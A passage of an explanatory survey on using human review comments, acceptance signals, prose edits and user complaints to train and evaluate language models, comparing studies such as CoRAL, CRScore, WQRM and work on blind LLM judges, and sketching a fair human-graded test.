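Training both models to imitate human comments made them much worse than no training. Kapadnis and colleagues attribute this to noisy and irrelevant comments. Coverage may also have dropped partly because the judge first listed everything a review should mention, while human reviewers often make a single point, but this explains the drop in relevance less well. The size of both drops is uncertain because GPT-4o mini was both the teacher and the judge, and the people who rated a sample of the reviews saw none from the models that had imitated human comments. Still, EnGRICH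 also found that imitating human critiques made a small model less accurate.

### Rewarding a comment for the change it leads to

CoRAL, developed by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, can base its reward on the code revision that followed a human comment as well as on the comment itself. They trained it on CodeReviewer's 176,616 records, each with the original code, a comment and the revised code. CodeLlama-7B first learned to imitate the comments. It then wrote its own and received a reward for each, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

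They tried two kinds of reward. The first measures how close a generated comment is in meaning to the human one. The second uses another copy of CodeLlama to attempt the change described in the generated comment, and is higher if that attempt resembles the code author's revision. They measured resemblance by the overlap between the two pieces of code and by the probability the second model assigned to the author's revision given the comment.

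Here is how the rewards would probably treat some invented comments on the first version of `parse_quantity`.

| Generated comment | Close to the human comment? | Leads to the author's revision? |
|---|---|---|
| "Negative quantities should raise an error" | Yes | Yes |
| "Add a check for n < 0" | Partly | Yes |
| "This function is badly written" | No | No |
| "Reject zero as well as negative numbers" | Mostly | Not quite |
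| "Explain in a comment what happens with 3.5" | No | No |

The fourth comment is the best of the five, but following it produces code that differs from the author's faulty revision. CoRAL doesn't run any tests, so it counts whatever change the author made as "correct". The reward therefore has the same weaknesses as evidence that acceptance has. The fifth comment may also be reasonable, but it gets little reward because this reviewer happened to raise a different issue.

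The next table gives the median BLEU score (0 to 100), which measures how closely the comments matched the wording of the human ones. For the reward based on probability, lower is better.

| Training | Median BLEU | Average reward measure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.05 | – |
| Probability of the author's revision | 7.31 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Closeness in meaning | 7.68 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
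| Overlap with the author's revision | 8.67 | 0.77 → 0.84 |

Surprisingly, comments rewarded for the code they led to ended up closer in wording to the human comments than comments rewarded for matching the human comments' meaning. This may be because a comment has to mention specific variables and functions to produce the right change, and human comments mention them too.

The overlap was already 0.77 before reinforcement learning, probably because most of the code stays the same whatever the comment says. Ben Sghaier and colleagues don't report the overlap that the human comments would produce, so it is hard to tell how much of the possible improvement the rise to 0.84 represents.

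Ben Sghaier and colleagues also had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, judge which comments were more useful. It rated CoRAL's comments more useful in 70% of cases and the imitation-only model's in 25%. On 100 pairs, its judgments matched a person's 76% of the time. But the imitation-only model may have been a weak baseline. Kapadnis and colleagues found that imitating comments from the same collection made their models worse, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues didn't compare CoRAL with CodeLlama as it was before imitation training.

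### One reference for many valid comments

BLEU is a poor way to judge a review comment, because two reviewers can both be right without using any of the same words. In *CRScore*, Naik, Alenius and colleagues (2025) give the example of a change that converts an identifier to text and checks whether it consists of sixteen zeros. The human reviewer asked whether the conversion would slow the program down. A language model said the condition was odd and unlikely ever to be true. Both comments are valid, but the model's scored only 0.0458 out of 1 on BLEU.

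On that scale, CoRAL's four medians run from 0.07 to 0.09. Even its best version usually shares little wording with the human comment, so the differences between versions are weak evidence about quality. Naik and colleagues also had people rate reviews from nine systems. The BLEU ranking correlated at −0.3 with the human ranking, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Using BLEU as a reward would penalize valid comments, as RM-NLHF's matching can. Measuring similarity in meaning wouldn't help in this example, because the two comments mean different things.

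CRScore replaces the human comment with a list of points that a review could make. A language model describes the change and its implications, and other programs look for common faults. A sentence in the review counts as relevant if it is close enough in meaning to a point on the list. The overall score is the F1 of precision, the share of sentences that match a point, and recall, the share of points the review covers.

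People judged 82.6% of the generated points to be correct. CRScore's ranking of the nine systems had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, slightly below the 0.98 of a GPT-based judge. For individual reviews, CRScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.54. These results may be somewhat inflated, since the raters were two of the paper's authors and graded the reviews using a corrected version of the same generated points.

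CRScore also leaves out what human reviewers care about. It gives every point on its list the same weight, whether the point describes a security hole or a minor matter of style, and human comments don't affect the score. A reward could instead use human comments and also give credit for other sound criticisms, as PaperCritic's does. Training PaperCritic on research papers also improved its reviews of code and stories.

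### Coding models trained on comments and acceptance

Meta trained a model to revise code in response to review comments, using pairs of its reviewers' comments and the changes that followed. After the first 2,900 pairs, contractors spent 14 weeks expanding the collection to 18,000. Maddila and colleagues then trained a small classifier on some of the human judgments about which pairs to approve, and used it to select another 46,000 in less than a day. In a test, people had also approved 88% of the pairs the classifier selected.

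They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to produce the engineer's change from the code and the comment. The middle column below shows results on 206 held-out examples, and the last column shows how often authors applied the suggestions in real use.

| Model | Same change as the engineer's | Suggestions that authors applied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59% | 13% |
| Llama, 2,900 pairs | 63% | 16.1% |
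| Llama, 64,000 pairs | 68% | 19.7% |

The figures for real use are uncertain because Maddila and colleagues give the larger Llama model's lead over GPT-4o as 6.6 points in one place and 9.2 in another. The Llama models had also trained on Meta's own code, which GPT-4o had never seen. The last model had more pairs than the second, but it could also read much longer inputs. The comments probably helped, but this comparison can't show by how much.

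Meta's model uses the comment as an instruction, so a reviewer still has to notice the problem. The model learns to satisfy reviewers rather than to write code they wouldn't criticize. In a randomized trial, reviewers who saw its suggestions took more than 5% longer because they were checking the AI's changes, so Meta began showing the suggestions only to authors by default.

Cursor uses acceptance without any comment. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, suggests a change as a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

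$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. The expected reward is 0.15 at a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 at a 10% chance.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model seems to have learned mainly when not to make a suggestion. Models trained on CodeReviewer can't learn this from human comments, because every record in that dataset includes a comment.

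Pressing a key to accept a suggestion shows only that it looked right at that moment. Cursor's reward for Composer also depends on what users do afterwards. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

The third approach uses the code before and after a change and ignores the discussion. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) assembles more than 350,000 preferences about code. Many come from GitHub changes, with the later version treated as better. These include only changes that a project accepted and did not later reverse, which removes some of the mistakes that acceptance alone would let through. Several language models also had to agree that each change had one clear purpose. The GitHub changes used for training date from before March 2019, so people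 rather than modern coding assistants wrote them.

The largest Themis reward model picked the better version 91.8% of the time on a benchmark that covers correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. The best existing reward model in the comparison reached 81.2%. Some test pairs were selected the same way as the training data, which probably favors Themis, although they came from different projects. The result still shows that a reward model can learn a great deal about code from revisions alone.

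### Learning to judge prose from edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) applies the same idea to prose. Its training data come from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and creative writing students from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs then improved. The students made about eight edits per paragraph. LAMP also includes quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing.

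Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of these paragraphs to train a *Writing Quality Reward Model* (WQRM), turning each paragraph into four examples. In two of them, the model chooses the better version, with the pair shown in a different order each time. In the other two, it scores each version separately. The most accurate WQRM started from ModernBERT-Large, a language model much smaller than the ones behind chatbots.

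They tested it on 4,729 pairs of texts from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each system agreed with the recorded judgment. Pangram's detector of AI-written text wasn't designed to assess quality.

| Pairs | WQRM | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-written passages | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Long pieces by people and AI | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
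| LAMP paragraphs kept out of training | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Chatbot answers judged by the public | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

On average, WQRM was 10 points more accurate than o3, the best of the general models. GPT-4o did worse than guessing, mostly because it preferred AI-written passages to human ones.

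WQRM's lead is less impressive dataset by dataset. Its training pairs compare pure AI text with AI text that a person has improved, so it could have learned to recognize signs of AI writing. Pangram's perfect score in the first row shows that recognizing AI writing is enough for part of the test. The paragraphs in the third row come from the same collection as WQRM's training data. On the remaining three datasets, WQRM averages 66.3% and o3 averages 70.8%. So the edits taught WQRM to predict what LAMP's editors would prefer and to recognize AI prose, but it wasn't a better judge of writing in general. The general models in this comparison, including o3, are also well behind those available today.

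### A test with professional writers

A reward model for writing is most useful if it can pick out better text from a policy's answers. To test this, Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same two models, trained on LAMP's edits, then produced 20 revisions of each draft. WQRM scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft.

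Nine professional writers took part, and three of them ranked each set of three texts. The revision with the highest WQRM score had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. A randomly chosen revision averaged 2.09, and the original draft averaged 2.26. Choosing the revision by its score therefore improved the average rank more than revising did, although the random revision had also passed WQRM's first filter.

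The writers agreed with WQRM's preferences 66% of the time overall, and 72% when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer can therefore use the size of the difference to judge how far to trust the reward.

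This is stronger evidence than most work on critiques offers, because people judged the selected text. But Chakrabarty and colleagues used WQRM only to choose among 20 revisions. They didn't train a policy to maximize its scores, which would exploit its errors much more.

### What an edit leaves out

An edited paragraph in LAMP contains about eight changes but gives only one preference, for the edited version over the original. The editor may have considered only one of the changes essential, and the pair doesn't show which. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the editors' changes one at a time, WQRM's median score rose by about 0.2 with each. WQRM can evidently detect small improvements, but this result doesn't show that it gives more weight to the important ones.

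Without a stated reason for an edit, a model also can't learn which other texts the edit would suit. An editor who cuts a simile from a product description may be happy to keep one in a novel. A comment such as "too flowery for a product description" would limit the lesson to that kind of text.

LAMP's editors never recorded their reasons, so Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to add them afterwards. Two professional writers provided five example explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed these to explain the preferences in the rest of the training data. The table shows how the explanations changed the average accuracy of reward models based on Llama 3.1 70B.

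| Training examples | No reasons | Reasons given as input | Model has to write reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 57.6 | 70.2 | 67.3 |
| Comparisons and scores | 60.6 | 69.4 | 68.9 |

Adding reasons invented by a language model raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points, but much of the gain came from the datasets that mix human and AI writing. On LAMP's own test paragraphs, accuracy changed by at most about three points. The much smaller ModernBERT model reached 74.3% without any reasons. The editors' real reasons might have helped more, but nobody can recover them from the finished paragraphs.

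*Themis* provides a simpler test of what a reason adds. Paul and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model on all their preferences without stating the criterion for each, such as security or memory use, and it reached 87.9% accuracy. The standard version, which usually received a description of the criterion in training, reached 89.8% when the test also named it. Including the criterion added about two points, even though it contains much less information than a reviewer's full comment.

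### House style and a handful of editors

Reviewers and editors enforce local conventions as well as general standards. In one of Meta's examples, a reviewer asks for a check on whether an entry exists. GPT-4o's change works but uses an old PHP function, while the models trained on Meta's reviews use a faster function from Hack, the language Meta prefers. That habit is useful at Meta but would be a fault at a company that uses PHP, and comparing the text before and after a revision doesn't show whether the reviewer was correcting an error or enforcing a local convention.

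Whether house style counts as a bias depends on who will use the model. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, and those versions should learn local conventions. A developer who wants a general reward model could compare edits from several organizations and give less weight to edits that only one of them makes.

The taste of a few editors is a harder problem because it can be mistaken for quality. LAMP's editors came from MFA programs, and Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited the nine writers in the final test through the mailing lists of top MFA programs. The writers' agreement with WQRM may partly reflect what such programs teach. WQRM did no better than chance at predicting the public's judgments of chatbot answers. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that these judgments are noisy, and no system predicted them well. Still, o3's 59.6% accuracy indicates that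 the public's choices had some pattern that WQRM missed.

A later version of WQRM depends on even fewer people, since five award-winning authors defined the top of its scale. To teach it about excellent human writing, the researchers added 100 paragraphs by these authors, which they assigned a score of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, which they assigned 7.5. The retrained model gave other passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for passages by language models given only short prompts. This shows that it could recognize such writing beyond its training examples, but the researchers had decided in advance that such writing deserved the highest scores.

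Training a reward model on more paragraphs from the same editors would make it better at predicting their changes, but wouldn't show whether anyone else agrees with them. A more informative test would exclude all of some editors' work from training and measure how well the model predicts those editors' changes. This requires a dataset that records who made each edit.

### When reasoning hurts a literary review

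In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) describe a case where training models on more reasoning made them perform worse. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to review stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. Each review gave a score and a comment on 14 criteria, such as pacing and originality. One version of each model learned to write only the review, and the other learned to write out a reviewer's reasoning first.

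| Model | Complete reviews without reasoning | Complete reviews with reasoning | Score agreement without reasoning | Score agreement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 85.9% | 0.515 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.98% | 87.1% | 0.524 | 0.495 |
| Nemotron-8B | 99.96% | 90.9% | 0.517 | 0.491 |

The agreement figures compare the models' scores with those in the source of the training data. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figures cover only completed reviews. All three models did better on both measures when trained without reasoning.

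In 89% of failures, the model repeated the same point until it ran out of room for the review. In one case, it wrote a sentence about the story's opening 703 times. About 96% of these loops began in three criteria that require a list of examples, most often pacing. The training data contained almost no such repetition, so the models hadn't simply copied it. In a test with Qwen3-8B, making word choice more random reduced the loops from 14.5% to 4.5% of stories, but the model's scores then agreed slightly less with the reference scores.

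Writing out the reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's agreement by 0.042 on stories it completed both with and without reasoning, but this gain was too small to make up for the failures.

No human editor contributed to this dataset. Two language models wrote the original reviews, a third combined them, and a fourth judged only 73% of a sample of the combined comments to be faithful to the story. So the result suggests a problem with long reasoning in small models, rather than with editors' explanations. An editor's margin note is usually a sentence or two about one passage, which gives a model much less opportunity to go wrong than a long assessment of 14 criteria. Liu and colleagues also didn't test larger models, which may be less prone to loops.

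## Why tests disagree about the value of user feedback

When a code reviewer's comment leads to a change, a program can often test the new code. Chat logs rarely allow this, so researchers usually have another model judge whether a complaint led to a better answer. Of two research groups that did this, one found user feedback to be a noisy training signal, while the other argues that the feedback works but LLM judges miss the improvement.

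### What the words of a complaint add

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint teaches a model more than its *polarity*, the fact that the user was dissatisfied. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many people were testing chatbots rather than using them for everyday tasks. GPT-4o-mini identified the complaints and wrote two new answers to each request, one when given only the request and one when also given the old answer and the complaint.

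They then trained two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. To test polarity alone, they also trained the models to favor answers users had praised over ones they had criticized. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench's 80 short questions, written for testing, and on 500 longer requests from real users in WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat.

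| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

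Comparing the last two rows shows that content raised both models' MT-Bench scores by about half a point but lowered their WildBench scores by 5 and 20 points. With LMSYS data, content slightly raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score, left Mistral's unchanged, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores. The polarity row isn't a fair comparison because its models learned from older chatbots' answers, while the others learned from GPT-4o-mini's.

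Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess what users left unsaid. That may help with short questions, but WildBench requests are about five times as long and usually state clearly what the user wants.

Two features of the experiment could also have made feedback look worse than it is. GPT-4o-mini saw the old answer only when it also saw the complaint, so it may have stayed too close to a weak answer. It also had to identify the complaints, and in conversations that the researchers had labeled in full, only 30% of the messages it classified as negative feedback were correctly classified. If the user had moved on to a new request, the revised answer may have addressed the wrong question.

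### When the request was the problem

Some complaints arise because the user's first message left something out. Liu and colleagues scored requests on seven qualities, including how specific they were. In LMSYS, requests that drew complaints scored 0.23 on average, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen requests. In WildChat, there was no real difference between the two groups.

The first answer may have been good, as with the friendly email that a user later wanted in a formal style. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, a judge who sees only the original request would be right to mark a vegan recipe down, because most people who ask for pasta don't need it to be vegan.

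Given only the original request, the researchers' reward model scored the feedback-based answer higher than the one written from scratch in 9% of WildChat cases and 19% of LMSYS cases. When the complaint was included, these figures rose to 44% and 48%. Hiding the complaint therefore explains most of the apparent harm, but the feedback-based answers did no better than the others even when it was included.

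Missing context can change which model looks better even when no complaint is involved. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), people compared answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to vague requests. Without context, they preferred Gemini, 49% to 40%. When both the models and the evaluators had plausible details about the user, such as a budget or level of expertise, evaluators preferred GPT-4o, 53% to 33%.

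### Revising with and without the complaint

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, responded with a test in which the model always sees the old answer, so only the feedback differs. They ran it on answers they had deliberately corrupted and on real chats. The version with corrupted answers has five steps.

1. The researchers take answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code and mathematics.
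2. Gemini 3 Flash introduces one error into each answer and writes a short complaint about it. For example, it might remove a condition from a database command, so that the command deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. It does this four times per answer, with a different type of error each time.
3. A model revises the faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without.
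4. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can see the complaint, checks whether each revision fixed the error.
5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also compares the two revisions without seeing the complaint and picks the better one.

For the real chats, the researchers used 1,000 complaints from ShareLM, a collection of public conversations. The last column of the table covers only cases where, according to the check in step 4, the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the one without feedback did not.

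| Test | Model revising the answer | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge preferred the only revision that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Deliberate errors | Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real chats | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real chats | Qwen3-8B | 53% | 26% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models fix more problems, but the judge often preferred the revision that hadn't fixed them. Across all the real chats, it preferred the revisions Gemini 3 Flash wrote without feedback 55% of the time and those written with feedback 33% of the time. A researcher who looked only at this comparison would conclude that feedback made the revisions worse.

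Don-Yehiya and colleagues think models struggle to judge what they can't fix. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions of the deliberate errors. Gemini picked the right revision 88% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72% when it had needed the complaint.

Their title is too strong, though, because the judge could usually detect the errors. When it compared each original answer with its corrupted version, it chose the original about 98% of the time. It did much worse with revisions, which differ in many other ways, so better style or structure probably distracted it. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers took revisions that still contained the error and revised them again, with or without the complaint. Even when only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, the judge preferred it just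 34% of the time.

The problem may also depend on the model that writes the revisions. In a small preliminary test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same judge picked the right revision 95% of the time.

### Does satisfying a complaint improve the answer?

In tests on real chats, a revision counts as successful if it satisfies the user's complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. If a user writes "add a table", a model that sees this message will add one far more often than a model that has to guess. Its higher success rate shows that it can follow an instruction, but not that the new answer is better.

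The deliberate errors are stronger evidence because the researchers knew something was wrong before anyone complained. They checked 64 of these corrupted answers by hand and found 92% were clearly wrong. Even here, the full complaint includes the correction used to check the revisions, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried vaguer complaints while still checking the revisions against the full correction.

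| Complaint | Gain for Gemini 3 Flash | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to fix the error | About 9 points | About 32 points |
| Identifies the problem | About 6 points | About 17 points |
| States only that the answer is wrong | About 3 points | About 10 points |

Giving the model the correction in advance can't explain the last two rows. They also suggest that polarity provided about a third of the benefit and content provided the rest, at least when every complaint is justified.

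Many real complaints are not useful to anyone else. Before the test on real chats, Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to other people with the same question, and the researchers discarded the rest. Liu and colleagues used no such filter, so the two groups were partly testing different feedback. Such a filter would remove the vegan pasta complaint, but it makes mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 86% of Gemini's classifications in a sample of 165.

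The check itself is a more serious weakness. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the deliberate errors but only 0.24 for 63 revisions from real chats. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if nearly all the verdicts are the same, but 0.24 is still too low to assume the check's verdicts are correct.

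Occasional errors in the check could distort the 34% figure, which comes from only 215 cases. Suppose 780 of Gemini 3 Flash's 1,000 revisions without feedback were actually satisfactory, and the check wrongly failed a tenth of them. It would pass 702, close to the reported 70%. The other 78 could end up among the 215 cases where only feedback seemed to help. If the judge preferred the revision without feedback in all 78, it would have been right in 73 of the remaining 137 cases, or 53%, which is still poor but no worse than guessing.

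The judge's choice may also be justified. A command that deletes the wrong accounts is unacceptable however well the answer explains it. But if a user complains about one missing example, a revision that still omits it but corrects two other faults could easily be better overall. Human comparisons could have settled this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found them prohibitively difficult because the answers were long and covered so many subjects.

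They also didn't train a model on the feedback. Their results show that a complaint helps repair the answer it refers to, whereas Liu and colleagues measured whether complaints improve answers to new requests. The losses on WildBench are hard to attribute to blind judges, since GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench and gave higher scores to most of the models trained on the content of complaints. GPT-4 may have missed more improvements on WildBench's harder requests, but neither group tested this.

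### A judge with the same blind spots

User feedback is most valuable when it supplies information a model lacks or points out something it would miss. A judge with similar knowledge is likely to miss the same thing. If a policy and its judge both give 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, the judge will score the policy lower for learning the right date.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern with questions in business, finance, mathematics and reasoning. Without a correct reference answer, LLM judges agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its agreement with the experts (kappa) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Reference answers written by experts largely solved the problem, and a small model with these answers could judge better than GPT-4o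 without them.

A stronger judge helps if it can infer what the weaker one missed. Qwen3-8B picked the right revision 68% of the time on the deliberate errors it could fix only with feedback, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same errors. But a stronger judge doesn't help when the missing information is in a document it hasn't seen, or is something the user meant but didn't write.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the chatbot replies that the passages it retrieved don't contain enough information to tell. A judge given only this answer identified no errors in three attempts. When the judge was also given the passages, it identified one that listed a price of $100–$300 per square foot. In a broader test of whether claims matched their sources, three judges were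 57–59% accurate without the source and 78–80% accurate with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

Acting on such a judge's advice can make answers worse. When Kumar and colleagues tested how well a model followed instructions, its first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them using criticism from a judge that couldn't see the instructions, they met only 70%. When it was told to revise without any criticism, they met 87%. A judge used as a reward could do similar damage during training, and a benchmark that relied on the same judge might not reveal it.

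### Designing a fair test

A fair test would start with one base model and one set of requests from real users. The developer would train a separate copy of the model on each kind of feedback, then compare the copies on new requests.

| Training data | What a comparison with full complaints would show |
|---|---|
| Full complaints | – |
| Paid choices between two answers | Whether complaints are better than preferences |
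| The same complaints, reduced to "dissatisfied" | What the words add |
| Revisions made without the complaints | Whether the gain comes from revising at all |
| Complaints shuffled among the conversations | Whether the gain depends on what each user wrote |

Each complaint can produce a pair, the original answer and a revision, so the developer could train nearly all the copies with DPO. The copy that learns only that users were dissatisfied would need a method for single labels. The paid labellers should first compare answers to the requests that drew complaints. In a second round they should work on random requests, because one advantage of paying for labels is being able to choose the requests. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, new answers to random requests were at least as useful on WildBench as new answers to requests that drew complaints.

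Both kinds of feedback should also take the same effort to produce, which is harder to arrange than giving each copy the same number of examples. *LILO* (2025), which uses language feedback to search for the option a person likes best, acknowledges that the effort of writing a remark is hard to compare with the effort of making a choice. In its experiments, one message could be worth more than 8 to 16 pairwise comparisons, especially early in the search, but that doesn't show how much longer a person would take to write a message than to make a choice.

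Money is a more practical measure. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took 61.5 seconds per choice. At that speed, if labellers earn $30 an hour, $5,000 buys about 9,800 choices. The same $5,000 spent on complaints would have to cover finding, filtering and checking them, as well as the revisions.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) shows why the budget matters. It compared human preferences with preferences generated by language models, spending the same amount on each. Generated preferences achieved high win rates for $200–$400. Human preferences needed a budget about a hundred times larger to match them on helpfulness, and never matched them on summarization. A test of user feedback should therefore try several budgets and include generated preferences as another comparison. It should also use more than one source of human preferences, since one widely used source did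 much worse than another.

Human graders should decide the result, and they need to be able to check disputed points. Before seeing any answers, experts could write a few questions about each test request, such as "Does this command leave active accounts alone?" The questions should cover everything a good answer needs. If they covered only the kinds of fault that users complained about, the test would favor the model trained on complaints. Graders would answer these questions using the relevant sources, running code where possible, without knowing which model wrote the answer. They would then judge the answer as a whole.

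Malaviya and colleagues used a similar order, first asking people to check whether each answer suited the user's stated needs and then to choose the better one. When the two answers met different numbers of these needs, evaluators agreed with each other 77–83% of the time, compared with 64–73% for evaluators without context. For the overall verdict, some graders should see one answer and others two, because Bansal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on choices between answers did better when graders also chose between answers.

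The test needs a lot of human grading. Suppose one model passes the experts' questions on 70% of requests and another on 75%. Detecting this difference with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level takes about 1,250 graded answers from each model. With three graders per answer, that is 7,500 grades to compare two of the copies. By comparison, Krumdick and colleagues collected 3,600 grades, and writing and checking each of their finance questions took about an hour.

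LLM judges can reduce this work, but not by much. A developer can have a judge grade many answers, have people grade a small sample of them, and use the sample to estimate and subtract the judge's average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail grades this is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human grades by

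$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge is right about the answers no more often than the tested model answers correctly. The factor is then at most 2, so even unlimited free verdicts from the judge would leave at least 625 answers from each model for people to grade.

Coding requests would be the easiest place to start because people would need to check fewer answers, but a test limited to code would provide little evidence about tone or taste.
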